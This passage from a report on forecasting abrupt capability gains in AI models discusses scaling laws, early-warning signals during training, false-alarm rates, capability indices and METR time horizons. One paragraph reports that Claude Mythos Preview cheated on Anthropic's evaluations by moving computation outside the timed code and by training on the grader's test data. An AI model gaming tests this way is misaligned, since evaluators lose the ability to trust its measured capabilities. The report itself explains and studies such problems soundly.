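They then fitted two scaling laws. In the ordinary one, the width shrinks as N^(−1/ν), with a best fit of ν = 8.1. In the other, based on an unusual transition found in thin magnetic films, the width shrinks only with the logarithm of N. Neither law describes the data well. The errors were 26.6 for the logarithmic law and 27.4 for the ordinary one, whereas an error near 1 would mean that a law fits to within the measurement noise. Pan and colleagues prefer the logarithmic law and say that it fits better on average, but in the four other cases the paper reports in full, neither law fitted consistently better.

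A calculation from the fitted values shows why the data could not separate them:

| Training images | Narrowing since 10,000 images, ordinary law | Narrowing since 10,000 images, logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 million | 2.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 billion | 5.2 times | 3.1 times |

The laws are indistinguishable over the range tested and diverge only far beyond it. A forecaster who extrapolates from small language models to large ones faces the same difficulty. The model sizes span a wider range, but there are far fewer runs at each size.

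### Why the method does not carry over to frontier models

Bi and colleagues needed 9,800 training runs for addition alone, but a frontier developer usually has only one full-size run. A single run has no variance, so the developer can't measure susceptibility or compute a meaningful Binder cumulant.

There is also no agreed measure of size. Successive frontier models differ in much more than parameter count, and any of the other differences could move the critical point. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proposes the scaling form as a hypothesis for language models, and its models include Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter model specialised for reasoning. These come from different developers and were trained differently, so if a curve were steeper for the largest, nobody could tell whether its size was the cause.

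Developers could run the tests properly on a family of small models, with the same data and methods and many seeds at each size. This would show whether a transition narrows with size within that family. Extrapolating the narrowing to a frontier model would still require a reliable value of ν, and not even all the experiments on clock arithmetic have produced one. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists proving such exponents for models that use attention, beyond a simplified linear version, as an open problem.

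Whether a change would become infinitely sharp in an infinitely large model matters little for safety, because a smooth crossover can be narrow enough to fall entirely between two tests, and a true phase transition can be wide enough in a real model to give plenty of warning.

### Comparing the width of a rise with the gap between tests

*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if an ability can appear after a small increase in scale or training, tests on intermediate versions offer limited assurance about the finished model. How much assurance they offer depends on how wide the rise in score is compared with the gap between tests. Width here means the distance in scale or training over which the score goes from 10% to 90% of its full increase.

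If nobody knows where the rise will come, the chance that at least one test falls inside it is the width of the rise divided by the gap between tests, capped at 100%. When tests are spaced by growth in training compute, both the width and the gap are measured on a log scale. Suppose an ability rises while compute grows by a factor of 1.5, and the developer tests each time compute has grown fourfold. The chance of catching the ability partway up is log 1.5 / log 4, or 29%.

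| Growth in compute during the rise | Test at every 4-fold increase | Test at every 2-fold increase | Test at every 1.5-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 13% | 26% | 45% |
| 1.5-fold | 29% | 58% | 100% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-fold | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single test partway up a rise shows that the rise has begun, but not how fast it is happening. To be sure of getting two tests within the rise, the gap between tests can be at most half the width of the rise.

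The same comparison applies within a training run, where narrowing with size affects whether tests catch the rise. Suppose an ability takes 8% of the training run to appear in a 1-billion-parameter model, and the developer tests every 2% of the run. About four tests fall within the rise. The developer then trains a 100-billion-parameter model on the same schedule. If the change is a crossover of fixed width, about four tests will again fall within it. If it narrows with ν = 8, the rise takes 4.5% of the run and includes at least two tests. If ν = 2, the rise takes only 0.8% of the run, and there is a 60% chance that no test will fall within it. To get four tests inside the rise, the developer would have to test every 0.2% of the run.

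The width must come from individual runs, because averaging can hide a sharp change. If the ability takes 1% of training to appear in any one run, but the starting point varies between runs by as much as 10% of training, the average curve will look about ten times wider than the rise in any single run. A developer who set the test schedule from that average would probably miss the change. The developer can still use the spread between runs to decide how long the period of frequent testing needs to be.

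When a score jumps between two tests, developers can also measure the width of the jump afterwards by testing a saved version halfway between them, then repeating this on whichever side contains the jump. Five extra tests narrow a gap of 2% of the run to about 0.06%. If the score still jumps across the smaller gap, the rise was at least that abrupt. If intermediate scores appear, the original tests were too far apart, and developers can use the measured width to plan the next run of a similar model.

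## Warning signs during training and how to score them

A developer can forecast even a rise in capability too abrupt to observe partway, if something measurable changes first. The best-studied case is a circuit that lets a language model copy patterns from earlier in its input. One part of the circuit forms before the copying starts, and a researcher has used that part to forecast when models in individual training runs would gain the ability.

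### A circuit that forms in stages

If a text mentions "Doctor Okafor" and later repeats the word "Doctor", a language model can give "Okafor" a high probability of coming next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces this behaviour to a pair of attention heads. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" carries a record of "Doctor". In a later layer, an induction head attends to the token whose record matches the current one, here "Okafor", and makes it more likely to come next. The induction head needs the previous-token head's output, so one-layer models do not form this circuit.

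Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also gained most of their ability to use earlier text. The researchers measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Kendiukhov (2025) reports in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that the change occurred at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and that the difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The evidence that induction heads cause most of this ability is strong for small, simple models but mainly correlational for large ones.

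An abrupt change in behaviour can hide gradual progress in the parts of a circuit. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models to label an image after seeing two labelled examples. The models guessed between the two labels for a while, then quickly became almost perfect. By holding chosen parts of the internal activity fixed throughout training, they identified three components that each developed smoothly and whose interaction may have produced the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that locating a jump in an overall score does not help to identify the components responsible, so researchers have to study the circuit itself to learn what to watch.

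Some forecasts need no look inside the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads begin to form after about

U = 573,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

updates to the model, where B is the number of text sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. With 512 sequences, it gives about 780. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed timings, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so a precursor is worth monitoring only if it improves on that answer.

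### Separating warning from detection

A signal can be closely related to an event and still give no warning of it. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, for a failure in which a model gets stuck repeating itself while generating text. Every stuck response ran to the length limit, so a rule that checked only for the limit separated stuck responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it could never fire before the failure began.

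The usual metric for such monitors, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case. It doesn't measure when the monitor fires. Among 27 trained monitors, the ranking by AUROC had a weak rank correlation (0.33) with the ranking by how much of the run-up to the failure each monitor flagged.

Correlation between alarm times and event times also fails to show how much warning an alarm gives. Suppose three training runs gain an ability at steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000. A late alarm goes off at steps 4,990, 5,990 and 6,990, and an early alarm at 4,000, 4,800 and 5,600. Both sets of alarm times correlate perfectly with the steps at which the ability appears, but the late alarm leaves 10 steps to react and the early one at least 1,000. An alarm that always went off 10 steps after the ability appeared would correlate perfectly too.

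A useful score reports a warning sign's lead time together with its false-alarm rate on runs where the ability never arrives. If one of those runs stopped too soon, an alarm counted as false may have been correct. A fairer test uses blocked runs, in which researchers make the ability impossible by removing something it needs from the training data or the model.

A timing forecast should come with an interval, such as steps 6,000 to 6,300, and the intervals should contain the event as often as the forecaster says they will. One way to set the width is to measure the forecast's errors on some runs, pick a width that would have covered 90% of them, and check that width on other runs. The researcher has to choose the signal, threshold and interval before collecting the test data, because with enough signals and thresholds, some combination will fit past runs by luck.

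### Forecasts for 30 nearly identical runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Howe applied these standards to induction heads. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. Howe counted the ability as present once a model's advantage on repeated sequences had reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The models reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score, which measures how much it attends to the preceding token, reached 0.10.

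The warning time had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the time the ability arrived, and the median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. Howe compared this with an alarm that went off when training loss fell below a threshold, choosing the threshold after seeing the results so that this alarm would perform as well as possible. The loss alarm had the same correlation, but it went off when the ability was already arriving, with a median lead of only 50 steps, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late.

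Howe had planned to compare the two signals by correlation alone, and the precursor did not outperform the other signal on that measure. The paper reports this as a failed prediction and recommends always giving correlation and lead time together.

To build intervals, Howe calibrated on 15 of the seeds and tested on the other 15. The resulting rule forecast that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the warning. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new models:

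| Test | Ability arrived within the interval | False alarms on blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 remaining seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New table of which tokens follow which | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The interval was 300 steps wide, while arrival times across the 30 original runs varied by 1,750 steps, so the precursor gave information that a formula based on the training settings could not. The interval's exact coverage is less certain, because 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as 82%. The third test also changed less than the paper's phrase "an entirely different language" suggests, since Howe generated the new language by the same method.

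### A language designed to cause false alarms

The blocked runs in the first experiment were an easier test than Howe had expected. Ten of them trained on text without repetition, where copying doesn't help prediction, and five had only one layer. Without repetition, looking back was useless because the current token was enough to predict the next one in this language. The score never exceeded 0.061 in those runs, though Howe had predicted that previous-token heads would form in the ten anyway and set off false alarms.

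Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the previous token helped predict the next one even without copying. Previous-token heads formed for that reason alone, and the warning went off falsely in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. A safety team that had tested the rule only on the first language would have reported no false alarms.

The fix was to require both the previous-token head and an early improvement in copying at the same test. This combined alarm did not go off in any of the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs that could learn to copy, it predicted the order of arrival times exactly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. By itself, the early improvement in copying gave brief false alarms in two runs of the trap language, and in the first language it had almost no correlation with the time of arrival (−0.03).

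The appropriate version of the alarm raised no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs. By the arithmetic for a score of zero, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, or 26% for the trap language alone, which had only 10 blocked runs.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

Howe had thought the fixed delay of about 975 steps was the part of the rule most likely to fail on new models. It held only because those models took about as long to learn as the earlier ones. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found a steadier pattern in which the warning typically came 84% of the way to the ability's arrival, so the ability arrived at about 1.19 times the warning's step number.

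Howe turned this into an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning step, then tested that fixed interval at a new learning rate. The actual ratios in all five runs fell inside it, between 1.16 and 1.23, and there were no false alarms.

The proportional rule works across more settings but is much less precise. For a warning at step 5,400, it forecasts arrival at about step 6,430, with an interval from 5,990 to 7,340. That interval is 1,350 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750-step spread among all 30 original runs. Five successes out of five are also compatible with the interval having a true coverage of only 55%. A developer who needed a precise forecast would have to calibrate a narrower interval on runs with its own settings. Nobody has explained why the warning comes 84% of the way to arrival. Howe suspects it has to do with competition between the things a model is learning,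 but has not tested this.

Larger public models show the same order of events. In OLMo-2, from the research institute AI2, the previous-token head had formed after 1 billion tokens, while copying was still absent. Copying was present in the next version Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens. In five sets of Pythia models, copying appeared after about 2.1 billion tokens. There, the precursor came earlier and the loss gave more warning than Howe had predicted. Public models don't provide a proper test of the timing forecasts. In Pythia, most of the rise in copying fell between two neighbouring saved versions, so even repeated runs with different seeds would reveal little about its exact timing.

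### Slowing recovery and growing fluctuations

Most abilities have no known precursor, so researchers have also looked for signals that would not need one. One candidate is critical slowing down, which scientists already use to look for approaching changes in ecosystems and the climate. According to *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), which applies the idea to electricity networks, a system nearing a critical transition recovers more slowly from disturbances, its fluctuations grow, and each measurement becomes more similar to the one before.

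A simple model shows how these signs are connected. Suppose a fraction a of any disturbance remains after each step, and each step adds new random noise with variance 1. The system's variance is then 1/(1 − a²), and the correlation between neighbouring measurements is a.

| Fraction remaining after each step | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
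| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer could notice the growing variance without knowing what the system was about to do. But training fits this model poorly, because changing the learning rate or batch size also changes the fluctuations, and they may not grow at all before a first-order transition.

There is little evidence that the method gives early warning for language models. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found slowing down in text generated by partly trained models. The mix of word types took longer to settle at some sampling temperatures. But the slowing appeared at about the same point in training as the transition, so it gave no lead time.

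Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer (2026) proposed a signal based on heat capacity, which in physics measures how much a system's energy fluctuates. According to Howe, they derived it for four kinds of transition but reported no lead time, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler signals. When Howe tried a broadly similar signal, it at first gave 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, the delayed jump in performance on new examples. But in a fresh test with the rule fixed beforehand, it raised false alarms on runs that could not grok. It had mostly been responding to changes Howe had made to the training procedure.

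### What happens when researchers count false alarms

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did count false alarms. They recorded the probabilities that small models gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and fitted a simple linear rule to the way these probabilities changed over a short stretch of training. An alarm went off when the rule's error rose well above its usual level for that run. The AUROC was about 0.93, which sounds excellent, but the results at particular thresholds were much worse:

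| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs with a timely warning | False alarms on other runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Wang and colleagues had chosen the middle rule in advance, but only 4 of its 10 alarms were right. On another set of seeds, the same rule gave no timely warnings. They therefore present it as a way to find periods worth inspecting, not as a general predictor.

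In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tested two other signals. The first was the effective rank of the network's weights, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. It fell fastest about 900 steps after grokking, so it could only confirm that the change had happened. The second measured how closely the weights resembled the periodic waves that networks use for clock arithmetic. It rose before grokking in nearly every successful run, but it also rose in all 12 runs that never grokked.

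Long lead times can also be misleading. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updated a model on two batches of data in both possible orders and measured how far apart the results were. A large difference means the loss surface curves sharply around the model's current parameters. The difference rose before grokking in every run where Xu detected a rise, sometimes with more than 95% of the wait for grokking still to come. Interventions that suppressed the related part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking, which is good evidence that the signal is related to the mechanism.

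The signal is much less useful for timing. In three runs with the same learning rate, it rose at step 200 every time, but grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu reports that the lead, the number of steps between the signal and grokking, grew slightly faster than the time to grokking, with exponents of 1.13 to 1.27. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would produce a similar result. Its lead would be 1,000 steps if grokking came at step 2,000 and 99,000 if it came at step 100,000, giving an exponent of 1.17.

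The lead times cover only runs that grokked. In Xu's earlier experiments, runs that did not grok still showed 30- to 50-fold growth in curvature. The alarm requires only a tenfold rise, although the signal must also exceed a fixed minimum.

### The local learning coefficient

Another general signal, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how freely a model's parameters can change without raising its loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the model's own. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A lower λ means that the parameters can change more freely without making predictions worse, and in that sense the model has found a simpler solution.

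For example, if a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², both parameters matter. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 100, so λ is 1. If the loss is just x², y doesn't matter, so the volume shrinks by a factor of only 10 and λ is ½.

The theory behind the coefficient also explains how a sudden switch could occur. An idealised learner with n training examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

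n × loss + λ log n.

The loss term grows faster than the complexity term as the number of examples n increases, so more data favours an accurate solution even if it is complicated. If a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a complexity coefficient 20 higher, the learner switches to it at about 20,000 examples. Both solutions may have existed all along, and neither needs to change abruptly.

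*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the coefficient in a language model with about 3 million parameters and divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as previous-token heads formed. Induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and the model got better at using earlier text during that stage. In this case, a general measurement did change before a known ability arrived.

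But the researchers identified the stages afterwards from a smoothed curve, and did not turn the coefficient into an alarm with a lead time and a false-alarm rate. They also found no significant change in the model during the last of the five stages, so a change in the coefficient might not mean that an ability will follow. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the coefficient tracks the onset of generalisation in small networks. The coefficient could therefore be good at detecting grokking without giving early warning of it.

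### What a dangerous capability would need

Howe's forecasts are the best evidence that a developer can predict a sudden ability during training, but they cover only one harmless ability in very small models, and Howe knew in advance which ability to look for and which circuit came first. Nobody has tested whether the 84% pattern holds for dangerous abilities. If it did, the warning for an ability that would appear on day 90 of a training run would come on day 76, leaving two weeks to respond.

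The closest test on a safety problem is by Nghiem and colleagues, who monitored seven traits inside models during harmful fine-tuning. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, their alarm went off before the rise in misaligned answers or at the same time. The alarms that coincided with the rise detected it but gave no advance warning. The method can still save effort by showing a developer when to run slower and more expensive tests of behaviour.

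If the circuit behind a dangerous capability is unknown, researchers would first need a model with at least a weak version of the capability, and many checkpoints from its training. They could then look for internal changes that came before the capability and intervene on them to check that the capability depends on them. If no such model exists, they would have to guess the precursor from related skills, and they might not be able to properly test that guess before the training run they were worried about.

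Developers would also need blocked runs, which are training runs meant to prevent the capability from forming. For a biological capability, a developer could train small models without the relevant scientific texts and check whether the alarm still went off. Some of these runs should be designed so that the suspected precursor is useful for a harmless reason. For example, a circuit for planning long laboratory procedures might form because it helps with ordinary chemistry. Frontier developers have no full-size blocked runs, so they would have to assume that false-alarm rates from small models carry over to large ones.

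A change in training methods could also undermine the alarm. In Howe's grokking experiments, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning, with no false alarms on runs that could not grok. When Howe altered the training in ways that shifted the timing of grokking, the forecaster's warning time fell to zero. The alterations had disrupted the signals that kept false alarms down. Developers change their methods with nearly every model, so they would have to retest the alarm each time.

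When a capability is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose the capability appears in 5 of 100 training runs, and the alarm goes off in all five but also in 9% of the others, the highest rate compatible with Howe's 33 silent runs. That would produce 5 correct warnings and about 9 false ones, which would be acceptable if a warning led only to extra tests, but wasteful if each one stopped a training run.

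## Telling a jump from noise between successive frontier models

Only the developer can watch for warning signs during a training run. Everyone else has to compare finished models, which usually differ in several ways at once, and a developer may release only a few a year. When a model scores far above the trend, it is hard to tell whether progress has sped up. Most of these comparisons use either a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, or a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate.

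### How a capability index is built

Single benchmarks wear out quickly. Early models all score near zero, and a few years later the best models all score near 100%. An index joins many benchmarks into one long scale with item response theory, which testing experts developed to compare people who had sat different exams. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

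score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting C, D and a to all the known results together lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The size of a point is arbitrary, because the formula fits equally well if every C and D doubles and every a halves, so scores on two separate indices are not comparable.

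The formula also shows what happens when models outgrow a benchmark. Suppose one has 200 questions and a steepness of 0.1 per point:

| Model's capability above the benchmark's difficulty | Expected score | Standard error of the capability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 1.4 points |
| 10 points | 73% | 1.6 points |
| 20 points | 88% | 2.2 points |
| 30 points | 95% | 3.3 points |
| 40 points | 98% | 5.3 points |

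Near the top of the score range, a 10-point gain in capability adds only 3 points to the score, so it can be hard to tell a real jump from a few lucky answers. Faulty questions make this worse. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, no model can score much above 98%, and every very strong model would appear to be about 40 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however much the models differed.

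The size of a jump in an index also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Suppose a new model improves by 12 points at coding and 2 points at everything else. Its index score rises by about 7 points if half the benchmarks test coding, but by only 4 if a fifth of them do. The choice of benchmark also mattered when Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around 2024 in four measures of progress. An index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, showed none. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training had not focused on working under such limits.

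### How a time horizon is fitted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It times human experts on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

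METR (2026) examined the weaknesses of the time-horizon method in March, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at about 12 hours. The test had around 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. That choice often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Repeating the same tasks does little to reduce this uncertainty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

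A few long tasks can therefore create an apparent jump. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But when METR dropped the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, while most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. On the private tasks, most of the doubling would probably disappear. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from a handful of tasks that involve optimising AI software. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Opus 4.6 may therefore be unusually good at optimisation, which is a narrower claim than a doubling of its general abilities.

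Because of how the curve is fitted, a model that stopped making careless mistakes on easy tasks could also seem to have a shorter horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Some apparent changes between models come from the measurement. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less, so part of the apparent progress between them disappeared. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest listed task lengths are probably overestimates, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR's rough correction would shorten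 them by 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

For these reasons, METR advises against reading much into whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Horizons also vary by subject. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks, so a jump in one field need not imply a jump in others.

### When the set-up changes along with the model

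Elicitation can produce a jump of its own. Evaluators usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to make a piece of code run as fast as possible, and Anthropic reported these speedups in its April 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Experimental scaffold |
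|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 190 times | 427 times |
| Mythos Preview | 399 times | not reported |

With the standard scaffold, the new model seems twice as good as the old one. But a better scaffold improved the old model's result by even more than that, taking it past the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic treats as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. An evaluator who had changed the model and the scaffold together could not have told how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, evaluators need results for all four combinations, including the missing one, the new model with the better scaffold.

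Even unintended differences in testing can distort a comparison between models. Anthropic found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could use a million, and reran Opus 4.6 to check its scores. Mythos Preview also cheated in ways Anthropic had not seen before in these evaluations. In one test it moved the computation outside the part of the program being timed, and in another it trained its forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded these runs, which would otherwise have looked like a leap in research ability.

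Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A tester who compared an unrestricted older model with Fable might wrongly record a decline in dangerous abilities.

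### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In the model's system card, it introduced the AECI, a version of Epoch's index that adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two connected straight lines to its models' scores over time and divided the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one.

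The estimated acceleration depended heavily on where the two lines met. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.7 gives a steadier measure. It fits one line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, and places Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at the old rate.

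Simple arithmetic explains why the ratios vary so much. If the breakpoint model lies on the trend and the new model is five months ahead of it, the slope ratio is roughly 1 plus 5.1 divided by the number of months between the two:

| Months between breakpoint and new model | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6-fold |
| 4 | 2.3-fold |
| 6 | 1.9-fold |
| 12 | 1.4-fold |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the highest ratio mostly reflects a five-month gain over a very short interval. The ratio alone can't show whether the faster growth will continue.

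If the eight earlier models were evenly spaced in time and scattered randomly around a straight line, a ninth would have to miss the extrapolated line by about 3.1 times the usual scatter before a forecaster could reject the old trend with 95% confidence. Mythos Preview's 5.8-point gap meets that threshold if the earlier models typically missed the line by less than about 1.9 points. Its score was also less certain than theirs, because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. A forecaster who applies this test to 20 releases that follow the trend should expect about one false alarm.

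To test the upward bend, Anthropic refitted the index after removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also repeated the analysis as of each earlier release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic calculates error bars by refitting the index on random subsets of the benchmarks, so they show how much the result depends on individual tests but not whether the whole collection favours one kind of model. Anthropic also fits the trend only to models that set a new record. A model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to set a record, so this rule can exaggerate a jump and then make the next model look disappointing.

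A general index can also understate the change that matters most. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a later version of the test. Nearly all its successes used the same two bugs, so the 250 trials were far from independent, but Mythos Preview still outperformed earlier models after Anthropic removed those bugs. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and also found a major advance in exploit development. A safety team that tracked only the general index would have seen five months of extra progress and missed a much larger change in one dangerous skill.

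### A score at the test's ceiling

METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR tested an early version in March and added the model to its public page in May, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

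That result neither confirms nor refutes the jump on Anthropic's index. The interval includes Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If horizons double every seven months, a model two months newer should reach about 15 hours, so the estimate is close to the trend. But the interval's upper end, 55 hours, would mean more than two doublings in two months. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or 19 months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview attempted largely the same tasks, so comparing their results directly would be somewhat more precise.

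Longer horizons are hard to tell apart because there are too few long tasks. Suppose one model has a true horizon of 30 hours and another 100, and β is 0.6 for both. On 16-hour tasks, they would succeed about 59% and 75% of the time. With ten such tasks, the first model would be expected to succeed on roughly six and the second on seven or eight, so chance could easily reverse their order and hide the threefold difference in horizon.

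A score at the ceiling still gives a lower bound. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview's horizon on these tasks exceeds eight hours, so a developer that had promised stronger safeguards at that level would know enough to act. It does not show whether the horizon exceeds 40 hours. Anthropic's research tests had a similar problem. They were designed to provide evidence that a model was below the threshold of concern if it failed, but recent models pass nearly all of them, so Anthropic no longer relies on them for this.

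METR still finds measurement getting harder. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses an index called MCI as well as time horizons. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports on a December 2026 METR note suggesting that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, whether a jump appears can depend on the token budget. For example, two models might both solve 40% of tasks with a small budget, but with a large one, the first might solve 45% and the second 70%.

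### What could explain the jump

Several explanations fit Mythos Preview's score, but they make different predictions about later models:

| Explanation | What later models should show |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Scores return to the old trend |
| A larger class of model | Mythos models stay a fixed distance above the trend, while Opus models stay on it |
| A one-off increase in training compute | The lead stops growing, then shrinks if compute returns to its earlier trend |
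| Better training methods | Opus models trained with the new methods also rise above the trend |
| AI-assisted research | The lead keeps growing in every class of model |
| Internal benchmarks that favour Anthropic | The jump is much smaller on Epoch's public index |

Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, seemed to offer an early test of what caused Mythos Preview's gain. It scored 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars. This fits the idea that Mythos Preview gained mainly from belonging to a larger class of model. But it is weak evidence against the other explanations, because Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in development to benefit from new methods, and Mythos Preview had had little time to speed up research.

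Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It said interviews with the people involved confirmed this, but did not publish the details. It also argued that AI was not yet doubling the pace of progress. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, and Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace would take a boost roughly ten times larger.

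That calculation depends on how much progress comes from researchers' output rather than computing power. If progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power, and a 40-fold boost is needed to double it, the power is about 0.19. A fourfold boost then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a power of 0.55, which would give 2.1. The same survey answer can therefore imply a speedup well below Anthropic's threshold or just above it. The survey also compared Mythos Preview with no AI help, but researchers already had help from earlier models, so the new model's effect on the trend would be smaller.

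### What the next models showed

By November, METR had much more evidence, including confidential data that Anthropic shared for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

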